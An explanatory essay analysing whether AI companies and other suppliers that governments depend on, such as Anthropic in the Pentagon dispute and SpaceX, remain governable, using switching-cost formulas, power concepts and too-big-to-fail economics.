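# Can AI companies that become essential to national infrastructure still be governed?

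## What would make an AI company too essential to govern?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are programs that follow instructions in ordinary language to answer questions, write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. There are few such companies, largely because the work costs so much. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), a report on the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 alone. Armies, government agencies and ordinary businesses now do part of their daily work with these models. Whether a state can still regulate, punish or replace a supplier it has come to rely on is an old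 question about railways, banks and arms makers that now applies to AI companies.

### How a model becomes infrastructure

A customer can buy access directly from the developer, either by subscribing or by connecting its own software to the model and paying for usage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets most of its money from usage fees. Kahn reports that business customers paid about $13.1 billion in usage fees in the first half of 2026, out of the $16.28 billion the company earned.

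Customers can also buy the same model through cloud platforms, which rent out computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The share of Anthropic's revenue that passed through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to prospectus figures in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese article that relays Reuters's reporting. Customers can also get the model inside another company's product. The defence contractor Palantir put Claude into Maven, a platform that gives armed forces intelligence analysis and help with targeting, and an officer who uses Maven may never deal with Anthropic.

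A frontier AI company's own government contracts don't show how much a state relies on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions a Defense Department award of up to $200 million but finds only one Anthropic contract in the public spending database, worth $18,960. Meanwhile, intelligence analysts, planners and cyber units across the national security agencies were reportedly using Claude.

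A model becomes infrastructure after the customer has bought access, as people build things on it. Maven contains prompts and automated workflows that engineers wrote with Claude's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to run a different model, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026). Each model also makes different mistakes, and staff adapt to them. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes users who had learned over months which prompts work badly and which answers to double-check. With a new model, they would keep checking for the old one's mistakes. Anthropic also placed its own engineers with the customer, which rivals did less, and a Pentagon official acknowledged that the company had become "deeply embedded", as Fortune (2026) reported.

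The government's approval process may matter most. US agencies can run software only after it has been formally assessed and granted an Authorization to Operate. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) reports complaints that this process is slow and duplicative. Approval of one model does not extend to its competitors. One contractor's chief executive told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. During that time, the number of other companies with good models made little difference there.

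Dependence is the loss a customer or state would suffer if a supplier's service stopped, given how long a replacement would take. Two offices that use a model equally can therefore depend on it to different degrees. Suppose each loses $100,000 for every day without the model. If one can install a substitute in ten days, it stands to lose $1 million. If the other must wait a year for a security approval, it stands to lose $36.5 million. Switching cost is a narrower idea. It covers the money, time and lost performance involved in moving from one supplier to another, which a customer bears even when it chooses when to leave.

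Many customers avoid being locked in to one AI supplier. Lockheed Martin said it depended on no single model vendor for any portion of its work, Fortune (2026) reported in another article. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let the customer cut usage or leave with little or no notice, and more than 80% of its revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The 80% figure shows that customers change models quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they change suppliers than it seems, because it does not separate customers who moved from one Claude model to the next from those who came over from OpenAI.

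### What it means to govern a company

A company is governable if an outside authority can impose rules on it, enforce them without unacceptable expense or disruption, and replace it or wind it up if necessary. A state might be able to do one of these things but not the others. All three require state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on expertise, information, staff, money and legal authority. A ministry without these will struggle to govern any supplier, essential or not, and that difficulty should not be attributed to dependence on the supplier.

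On the first test, the state has some choice about what its rules apply to. It can regulate each model or, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes, the whole company once its spending on research or computing passes a threshold. Company-wide rules can cover things that inspecting a finished model would not reveal, such as how the company guards against sabotage by insiders. As the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs such as chips, but a small number of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

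The second test depends on who a penalty would hurt. A fine costs the company money and costs the state almost nothing. An order to stop the service also hurts everyone who relied on it, which may include the agency that gave the order. The third test covers both replacing a company and winding it up. Replacing it means having another supplier take over its work. Winding it up means closing it in an orderly way while somebody keeps the necessary services running. A state could be able to replace the company in government offices without having any plan for winding it up.

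An AI company can refuse a government's terms and still be governable. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on two limits on the use of Claude, ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. An AI company sets such limits in its usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of its models. Governments can instead ask for an "any lawful use" (or "all lawful uses") clause, which lets them use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's policy. A company that rejects this clause has declined a sale without breaking any rule, and its refusal alone does not show that the state has lost control of it.

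### Large, too big to fail, hard to replace, influential

People who worry about AI companies tend to treat four conditions as one. The best known, being too big to fail, comes from banking. Ben Bernanke, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that a firm is too big to fail if its sudden liquidation would severely harm other financial firms and the economy, whether because of its size, its complexity, its ties to other firms or the critical functions it performs. The state is therefore expected to rescue it. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* adds that the label reflects policymakers' judgement, and that a firm can receive it for its ties to other firms even if it isn't large.

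Zhang's *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* applied Bernanke's criteria to the AI industry in late 2025 and found it large enough and interconnected enough, but not yet critical. That last finding is now out of date, since Reuters described AI tools as essential to the US military a few months later.

Hypothetical companies help distinguish the four conditions. Halden, for example, meets only one of them, size. It sells an AI companion to 200 million subscribers and earns more than most carmakers, but it has no debts or lobbyists, and if it closed tonight, its users would switch to a rival's app tomorrow.

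Corvane has ninety employees and an unremarkable model that its customers could replace within a week. But it has guaranteed the loans on dozens of data centres. Its sudden bankruptcy would leave several banks short of money at once, so a government could not safely let it fail.

Ostrey is smaller still and has no debts. It is hard to replace, because it makes the only model approved to read one navy's sonar records and a substitute would take 18 months. But if Ostrey went bankrupt, the navy could buy the model from the liquidator and keep it running. The owners would lose everything, and no bank would be affected.

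Brightmoor has a poor model and hardly any customers, but it is politically influential. Its founder gives generously to both parties and employs several former senators, so ministers return its calls.

Real companies combine these conditions, which makes the conditions easy to confuse. Even the simplest one is hard to measure. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer spends a dollar on Claude through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of a similar sale, roughly 20 cents.

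Brightmoor has instrumental power, the influence a company gains through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donating and hiring officials. Ostrey has structural power, the influence a company has because others need what it supplies, even if it never lobbies or threatens anyone. Limits on donations would reduce Brightmoor's power but not Ostrey's.

### The argument that dependence erodes control

The worry about essential AI companies is mostly a worry about structural power. As an argument it has four premises:

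1. Frontier AI companies perform functions that the state cannot interrupt.
2. The state cannot replace these companies quickly.
3. A state that can neither interrupt nor replace a supplier cannot credibly threaten it.
4. Without a credible threat, both the law and the company's own promises rest on the company's goodwill.

If all four premises are true, law and promises already depend on goodwill. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false, and each has a weakness.

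Premise 1 has to mean that the state cannot interrupt a model's service without causing more harm than it would accept. It cannot mean that the state is physically unable to switch a model off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both for every customer until the government lifted the order on June 30. This is rather weak evidence about the premise, because Anthropic had released the models only on June 9 and hardly anyone had had time to build on them. Even so, the order did some harm. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports the objection of Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, that companies use these models to find flaws in their own code, so taking them offline hurts defenders as well as attackers.

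Premise 2 has a gap, because an army may depend on AI without depending on any particular supplier. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that needing AI does not directly mean needing OpenAI, but that it is hard to see the rest of the industry surviving OpenAI's collapse. That argument concerns a financial collapse. A state that only wants to change suppliers can turn to a rival or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer. The quality of the substitute and the time needed to approve it will vary between offices, so premise 2 may well hold for a classified network but not for a tax helpline.

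Premise 3 looks the most doubtful as it stands. Governments can threaten suppliers with many penalties short of interrupting their service, including fines, taxes, prosecution of executives, and the loss of future contracts. One of the heavier penalties is a supply chain risk designation, a formal US finding that a supplier endangers national security, which excludes its products from covered government systems. The premise needs the added claim that the company could respond to a fine by withdrawing the service, or could let the state fear that it might.

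But AI companies depend on governments too. Anthropic has committed itself to at least $475 billion of future computing purchases, much of which it owes whether or not it has customers, so it can hardly afford to stop selling. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company had warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cause lost revenue and disruption. A small country with no frontier company of its own has much less to threaten AI companies with. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that technology firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute.

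Premise 4 concerns the promises companies make in usage policies and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published statement of the dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The premise assumes that only the state can punish a company for breaking these promises, but customers sometimes can too. When OpenAI took over the Pentagon's classified work in early 2026 on looser terms than Anthropic had wanted, users and staff protested, and OpenAI afterwards added limits on surveillance. One episode of public anger is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that goodwill and state punishment are not the only things that can constrain a company.

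### The rival prediction

Some writers think the same dependence would have the opposite result, with the government taking control of a supplier it can neither interrupt nor replace. Premise 3 leaves this option out. Seizure keeps the service running because the models and data centres stay in place under new control, and the engineers may stay too.

The case for governing these companies is partly about legitimacy. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is really about who ultimately controls security capabilities that private companies build and run. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* argues that companies should be free to innovate but should not have "private sovereignty" over decisions about national defence.

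The rest of the case is about power. jhallard, who wrote *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* after some years of technical work at such a lab, explicitly assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite any law in its way. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company has conceded the central premise behind state control if it withholds a model from the public because of what the model can do to critical software. That seems too strong, because the company has conceded only that somebody should decide who gets the model, and a licensing office could do that without owning anything.

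Governments can move in this direction without seizing companies. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, already lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, sees the state drifting from regulator towards partner, guarantor and sometimes owner. He cites Donald Trump's suggestion in June 2026 of public stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, that would give a public fund votes and board seats.

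However, a small stake doesn't fit the rival prediction well, because it gives the government little control and a reason to dislike anything that lowers the share price, including fines. Sidley acknowledges that governments which own AI companies may become reluctant to regulate them. The erosion argument would then be correct even though the state looked more powerful on paper.

If dependence erodes control, there should be cases in which a government finds a breach, has the power to punish it, and holds back because it needs the service. A missing penalty alone would not show this, since officials may have lacked evidence or approved of the conduct. It would be much stronger evidence if two companies committed the same breach and the one the government could not drop received a lighter penalty than the one it could. Exemptions that officials repeatedly renew because no substitute is ready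 would also count, as would a company abandoning a published safety commitment without losing anything.

If governments take control of AI companies because they depend on them, that control should tighten as dependence grows. Compulsory orders, government-held voting shares, and official say over what a lab trains or releases should appear first at the companies the state would find hardest to do without. The takeover of a company the government barely used would need another explanation.

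If a government fined a company on which it relied heavily, and the company paid and kept providing the service, with neither a retreat nor a takeover, that would count against both predictions. The Pentagon's removal of Claude also matters to both, because the rival prediction relies on premises 1 and 2 of the argument it opposes. A state that can change suppliers in reasonable time and without much loss has no need to give way to the company and little reason to seize it.

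## How does dependence weaken the power to regulate?

Officials who rely on an AI company may hesitate to punish it for several separate reasons. Stopping the service may hurt them more than the offence did. They may not understand the product well enough to prove an offence. They may fear helping China or angering voters and businesses who like the product, or the company's lobbyists may have persuaded them. Lobbying is purely instrumental power, but the other reasons are wholly or partly structural, so a company can benefit from them without trying.

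### Fear of interrupting the service

An official who cuts off a supplier is held responsible for every service that stops as a result. Cloud outages give some idea of how many services that can be. *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) describes the few companies that dominate the cloud as a "choke point" in the economy, because businesses in every industry now run on their machines. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in December 2021, Netflix and the trading platform Robinhood went down, and Delta and Southwest airlines had to stop some services. Another failure in October 2025 disrupted Lloyds Bank, the messaging app Signal and the British government's website, Gov.uk.

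These interruptions were accidental and brief. They show how far a disruption spreads, but not how long a customer would need to replace Amazon permanently. On the difficulty of switching, *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) cites a US Government Accountability Office review in which six federal agencies faced higher costs and fewer choices because of restrictive software licences. Some had to buy licences again to use the same software in the cloud. Cloud companies have also offered the US government discounts of up to 75%, which encourage agencies to move more of their systems across, and each move makes leaving more expensive.

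This is structural power. Amazon never has to remind an official about the outages.

### When a threat to leave is credible

A government can estimate, at least roughly, how much an interruption should worry it. Suppose it is thinking of removing a supplier. Let v be the monthly value of the service, T the number of months the government would go without it, and K the one-off cost of moving to a replacement. Let q be the replacement's quality as a fraction of the original's, and H the number of months for which the quality gap lasts. The cost to the state is then

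C = vT + K + (1 − q)vH

The first term is the loss while there is no service, and the last is the loss from using a worse service. Let B be what the state gains if its rule holds, either because this company obeys it or because the replacement does. The threat of removal is credible only if B exceeds C. Otherwise the company can work out that the state would be worse off carrying out the threat than dropping it.

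In an invented example, an agency gets $50 million of value a month from an AI model. It has no replacement ready, so it would wait six months, spend $100 million on the move and then use a model 90% as good for two years:

C = (50 × 6) + 100 + (0.1 × 50 × 24) = $520 million

A second agency uses the model just as much but has kept another supplier tested and approved. It would wait one month, spend $20 million and get a model 95% as good:

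C = (50 × 1) + 20 + (0.05 × 50 × 24) = $130 million

If compliance is worth $300 million to each agency, only the second can make a credible threat.

In this example, the wait matters more than the quality of the replacement. Even if the first agency had a replacement model as good as the original, it would still lose $400 million, and its threat would not be credible. If it cut the wait to six weeks and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to $295 million, and the threat would be barely credible.

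An agency can also lose its threat by using the product more. With the first agency's other numbers fixed, C passes $300 million once the service is worth about $24 million a month. An agency whose use grew from $20 million to $40 million a month would pass that point even if the company did nothing. However, B may grow as well, since a rule about how a model handles intelligence matters more when the model handles more of it. The argument that dependence erodes control holds only if C grows faster than B. That seems likely for a rule about paperwork, but less likely for a rule against sabotage.

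Even a credible threat to cancel a contract can fail, because the company will give up the contract if obeying the rule would cost more than losing it.

### What only the company knows

Regulators often have to ask a company about its own product. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI declined to publish the model's size, the hardware and computing used to train it, or how the company assembled the training data. Chesterman likewise includes expertise among the things that effective governance needs and frontier AI companies increasingly control.

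Regulators' reliance on companies for information is structural, because it would exist even if every company were honest. The products are complicated, and many of the people who understand them best work for the developer. A company that hides what it knows gains instrumental power as well. Späth and Molinero Junior cite court filings in a case that US school districts brought against Meta and other social media companies. The filings indicate that Meta shut down internal research after finding evidence that Facebook harmed users' mental health.

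The expected value of B falls when an agency cannot reliably confirm that a company has complied. Suppose the second agency above could confirm compliance only 40% of the time, and an unconfirmed promise was worth nothing to it. Its expected benefit would fall from $300 million to $120 million, which is less than the $130 million cost of removal. The agency would have spent money keeping a second supplier ready and still could not credibly threaten removal. Disclosure laws and government testers would help agencies confirm compliance, and neither requires switching off a model.

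### The China argument

Companies and politicians often claim that restraining American AI companies helps China. Making that claim to officials is a use of instrumental power, but it works partly because officials already want their country to lead in AI and need the companies for that.

Tan and Thelen trace how closely the AI industry and the government came to work together. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised on how AI could serve American security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included top executives from Microsoft and Amazon. Later, the Biden administration attached conditions to its support for the industry, including security measures and the use of renewable energy, but the second Trump administration removed them. That administration disliked regulation in many other areas too, so rivalry with China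 may not have been the main reason.

The argument about falling behind China is much stronger against some rules than others. A country that stopped training new models on its own could well fall behind, but a fine for mishandling personal data does not slow research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, accepts that a state acting alone risks losing ground to rivals. It proposes an agreement that each side can verify, and cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

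In *Becoming a State Project*, Theine and Bettin (2026) make the more radical claim that states are starting to adopt the survival and dominance of particular AI companies as their own aims. Frontier AI companies seek the state's contracts and patronage, whereas earlier platform companies tried to bypass it. If they are right, the main effect is to lower B. A government that wants a company to dominate gains little from a rule that slows the company down, and may even count compliance as a loss. It would then not threaten to remove the company even if removal were easy, and a second supplier would not help. The government might also rescue the company if it failed.

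Theine and Bettin describe an arrangement that is still emerging. Their evidence about the industry's costs, concentration and relations with governments can show that a state has reasons to protect a company, but not that protection has replaced regulation.

### Customers who take the company's side

Thelen's earlier work with Pepper Culpepper, *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), explains why politicians defer to companies such as Amazon and Google even when nobody is lobbying them. Consumers like the companies' services and would resent rules that made those services worse, so politicians expect a backlash if they interfere. Culpepper and Thelen argue that consumers' support for the companies weakens when they start to think as citizens rather than customers, for instance after learning of privacy breaches.

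This probably applies to a chatbot that millions of people open every day, but less to a model that runs inside a bank's fraud department, where the bank's customers may not know it exists. Tan and Thelen find that cloud companies sell almost entirely to other organisations, and that one large client can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Their likely allies are therefore companies such as Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, which use cloud services to hold off competitors from the technology industry. These companies are far fewer than Amazon's shoppers, but they can afford their own lobbyists.

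Business customers may not be very loyal allies, though. Tan and Thelen also cite a survey in which 81% of cloud customers used more than one provider. A business with two suppliers would fight a ban on AI, but it has less reason to defend either supplier against a fine. Their support therefore protects the industry better than any one company.

Barnett expects the public to resist restraints on AI more if it takes over dangerous work, contributes to medical breakthroughs or becomes a companion in people's personal lives. Job losses and criminal misuse could turn opinion against AI. Public reliance gives a company political power without any campaigning, but the company can also use that power deliberately by asking its users to write to their representatives.

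### Lobbying and hiring

Späth and Molinero Junior report that Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were three of the four companies that spent the most on lobbying the US government in 2024. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also paid much of the cost of a programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices working on AI rules. Barnett mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

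These examples show access and effort, but it is harder to show that either changed a law. Späth and Molinero Junior's main legislative case is the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins, private digital currencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Technology companies had wanted to issue stablecoins for years, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had stood in their way. The Act removed the bureau's authority over stablecoins and closely matched positions that David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had publicly argued for. This suggests influence, but an administration that already favoured cryptocurrency might have wanted much the same law without Meta's help.

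Späth and Molinero Junior connect lobbying to dependence through what they call the "privatization-dependency loop", in which an agency outsources a function and comes to rely on the supplier. That reliance gives the supplier political leverage, which it uses to win the next contract, and the agency then relies on it more.

One of their main examples is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Its annual revenue from Defense Department contracts rose from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, while Musk's political influence grew. But they also report that SpaceX cut the cost of launching spacecraft to one-eleventh of what it was with NASA's Space Shuttle. Any government would buy more from a company that did that, whoever owned it, so the growth in contracts is weak evidence for the loop.

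### Penalties that interrupt nothing

The formula for C applies only to removing a supplier, not to fining one. Singh and Reuel note that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for large online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, and no user would lose service.

A company that withdrew over a fine for past conduct would still owe the money and would also lose the customer. Threatening to leave makes more sense while legislators are debating a rule, because a company that leaves can avoid the cost of complying with it.

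AI companies want governments to give them building permits, grid connections and legal protection, as well as contracts. Singh and Reuel report that Google and OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on the material they use to train models. A government can refuse such requests without disrupting any service it already uses. But cutting the power to a working data centre stops the service and brings back all the costs in the formula.

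Tan and Thelen think that physical assets have given the state more power over technology companies. Platform companies with few buildings could move their operations to a country with friendlier rules, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested more than $200 billion in 2024 alone in data centres, which they cannot move. Tan and Thelen suggest that this helps explain why technology executives who once opposed Trump began to court him, though they acknowledge other explanations, including fear of reprisal and dislike of the Biden administration's policies. They conclude that the dependence between the state and these companies "runs both ways".

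The country where the data centres are located has most of the leverage. A European ministry that relies on an American cloud company has less. Tan and Thelen describe European officials worrying that a hostile US administration could cut off their access.

Because AI companies and states depend on each other, a company's gain is not always the state's loss. Singh and Reuel sort the relationship into four types, according to which side acts and whether the other side gains or loses power. The Chinese company DeepSeek strengthens its state by following censorship rules and supplying models for government services. The US government strengthens AI companies by removing regulations and backing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres and other AI infrastructure. Singh and Reuel give one main case for each type, which shows that all four occur but not how common each is.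 They also admit that their framework leaves out later effects. For example, a company that helps a government with surveillance may strengthen it at first, but the government may later be unable to stay in power without the company's technology.

### Which effects a government could undo

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how reversible each one is. Some are almost impossible to reverse, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody could recall all the copies. Barnett rates societal dependence and public support as "difficult" to reverse and AI company influence as "reversible".

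That ordering makes sense because a new government can stop listening to a company's lobbyists on its first day, but would need much longer to rebuild an economy that has reorganised its work around AI. But Barnett also marks each pathway as making the other worse, so influence may be harder to reverse in a society that already depends on the companies. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the paper warns that there are no clear points of no return, so a government could pass one without noticing.

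Barnett discusses a halt to the training of dangerous new models, a much bigger step than punishing one supplier. Yet the halt would avoid most of the costs in the formula, because it would ban training above a certain amount of computing but let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. T would be zero for those users, who would lose only future improvements. An economy that depends heavily on today's models could therefore withstand such a rule, although investors who had paid for data centres in the expectation of better models would dislike it.

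### The SpaceX dispute of June 2025

SpaceX is a useful test of these ideas because the US government relied on it heavily and the president openly threatened to drop it. On June 5, 2025, after Musk had criticised his tax and spending bill, Trump threatened to terminate the government's contracts with Musk's companies. According to Reuters' *Musk-Trump breakup puts $22 billion of SpaceX contracts at risk* (2025), Musk responded that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. NASA's other option was the Russian Soyuz. Within hours, after a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, Musk replied: "Good advice. Ok, we won't decommission Dragon."

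The White House then told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of their SpaceX contracts. People familiar with the order told Reuters that its purpose was to prepare for possible retaliation, and one described the review as "for political ammunition". On June 9, an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" giving the value of each contract and whether viable competitors existed. The contract values correspond to v, and the information about competitors would give some idea of T.

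Trump officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were critical to national defence and NASA's missions, although some remained under scrutiny, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) repeats the finding from the same Journal report, so it is not independent confirmation.

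This is good evidence that a government can want to drop a supplier, look into it and decide the losses would be too great. It is much weaker evidence about regulation. Trump was angry with SpaceX's owner over a tax bill and was not accusing the company of breaking a rule. The state therefore had no compliance to gain, and B was close to zero unless it includes the president's satisfaction. Here, dependence protected a company from political revenge, which even people who worry about SpaceX's power might welcome.

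The law may also have protected SpaceX. Lori Garver, a former NASA deputy administrator, told Reuters that cancelling the contracts would probably be illegal. The scorecards also came from agencies that used SpaceX's services, and an agency that wants to keep using SpaceX's rockets has a reason to call them critical.

Musk's threat was no more credible than Trump's. Decommissioning Dragon would have put a NASA contract worth about $5 billion at risk and given the government a strong reason to find another supplier. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote at the time that the episode raised concerns about the nation's dependence on "a single individual" for key national security services. That dependence was real, but Musk could not do whatever he liked. Pentagon officials were meanwhile considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defence system, which would have penalized the company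 without interrupting existing services.

Trump and Musk later reconciled. *Trump and Musk* (2026), by the left-leaning nonprofit Democracy Defenders Fund, reports that in the 17 months after the quarrel, Musk's companies won new federal contracts and grants worth $10 billion or more, and that regulators eased rules or demands on them several times. Structural power could explain this, because the government still needed the rockets. Instrumental power could too, because Musk had spent nearly $300 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and was again among the president's allies. The contracts alone don't show which mattered more.

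SpaceX is hard to replace. By the American Enterprise Institute's count, it carried out nearly 94% of US orbital launches in 2025, while Politico puts the share at 85%. In October 2026, Politico reported that SpaceX's plan to retire its Falcon 9 rocket had left the Space Force scrambling. According to *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), which relays that report, the Space Force tried to book launches for three future satellite missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them.

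The government had other suppliers, but they were in trouble. Booster problems had grounded United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket, and a Blue Origin rocket had exploded in May on the company's only Florida launchpad. During the Vulcan grounding, the Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX, according to the headline of SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). The invented agency with a second supplier waited only one month because that supplier was operating. A backup that a government pays for may be unavailable when it is needed.

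A better test of regulation may be coming. On October 13, 2026, Ukraine's government said that its access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had been throttled (Reed, 2026, *Throttling Ukraine's Starlink access heightens concerns over Musk*). Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations into Musk's role, and the new Democratic majority is likely to hold them. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the US government has no replacement for SpaceX on critical missions and probably won't have one for years. Musk responded in November that he was "happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want".

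Governments are trying to shorten the wait for a replacement for SpaceX. The Pentagon has conditionally committed to lend $150 million to Rocket Lab, a competitor, and NATO allies want alternatives to Starlink, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). But Congress doesn't need to wait for a replacement to question Musk under oath. If investigators find that the slowdown broke a law or a contract and SpaceX still pays no penalty, that would be much stronger evidence for the erosion argument than anything that happened in June 2025.

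## Would a government let a leading AI company fail?

Officials may go easy on an essential company because they fear that a heavy penalty would bankrupt it. The company could also go bankrupt by borrowing too much or selling too little. The government would then have to pay for a rescue or let the company fail, and its choice would depend partly on which other organizations would fail as a result.

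### What a crash could damage

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The Next Web, which reported the figure in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), notes that the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Senator Adam Schiff, in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), puts AI investment in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion and the industry's share of the US economy at 3.6%.

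The boom has added much less than that to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market, he put the gain at about 0.6%.

Shareholders have more at stake. A House resolution by Representative Greg Casar (2026) attributes as much as 75% of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022 to AI-related stocks. It also values one AI company at about 16% of GDP, whereas the leading technology company of the 1990s peaked below 6%. That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect from it, while GDP is one year's output. According to Schiff, the sector lost $500 billion in value during the first six days of a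 scandal involving Nvidia and its former chief executive. Shareholders bore that loss, and the chips and data centres remained.

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest on record, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4, according to Fortune. Swings like these can ruin some shareholders even as the company keeps paying its bills.

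Debt is more dangerous, because lenders who lose money may stop lending to everyone else. Schiff says that banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit funds are financing the expansion. They often lend through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to hold certain assets and debts. This makes it hard to see who would bear the losses. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) describes a bill that would direct a Treasury research office to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI. Without such data, regulators will struggle to tell whether the collapse of one AI company would start a banking crisis or only hurt its investors.

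### What the Continental Illinois rescue saved

A rescue can save the company, its investors or the service its customers use, and a government may want to save only one of these. The 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, made the phrase "too big to fail" famous and shows that a government can save some of these without saving them all.

The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* appears to tell the bank's story without naming it. The bank gave up a conservative strategy in the mid-1970s and within a few years was the country's largest commercial and industrial lender. Many of its loans went bad, including about $1 billion of oil and gas loans bought from a small Oklahoma bank. In May 1984, large depositors began withdrawing their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation normally covered deposits only up to $100,000, but it promised to protect all of the bank's depositors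 and general creditors. The agency later took over billions of dollars of bad loans and 80% of the bank's ownership.

The bank stayed open, so its customers kept their service. Its top managers lost their jobs and its shareholders eventually lost almost everything, but its lenders got their money back. That September, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw, in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990), found that his statement benefited shareholders in the banks that investors thought he meant, while shareholders in other banks lost. Investors had relied on a list in the Wall Street Journal that differed from the Comptroller's own, so some shareholders profited from the expectation of a rescue that the government had not intended.

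### Why an expected rescue encourages risk

Lenders charge a risky company extra to cover what they expect to lose. Let p be the chance that the company defaults in a given year, L the share of the loan that lenders would then lose, and g the chance that the government would repay them. The extra interest they need is roughly

s = p × L × (1 − g)

Suppose a company owes $50 billion and has an 8% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. If nobody expects a rescue, lenders would charge an extra 4.8% in interest to cover their expected losses, or $2.4 billion a year. If they think there is a 50% chance of a rescue, the extra interest falls to 2.4% and the company saves $1.2 billion a year, even though the government has promised nothing.

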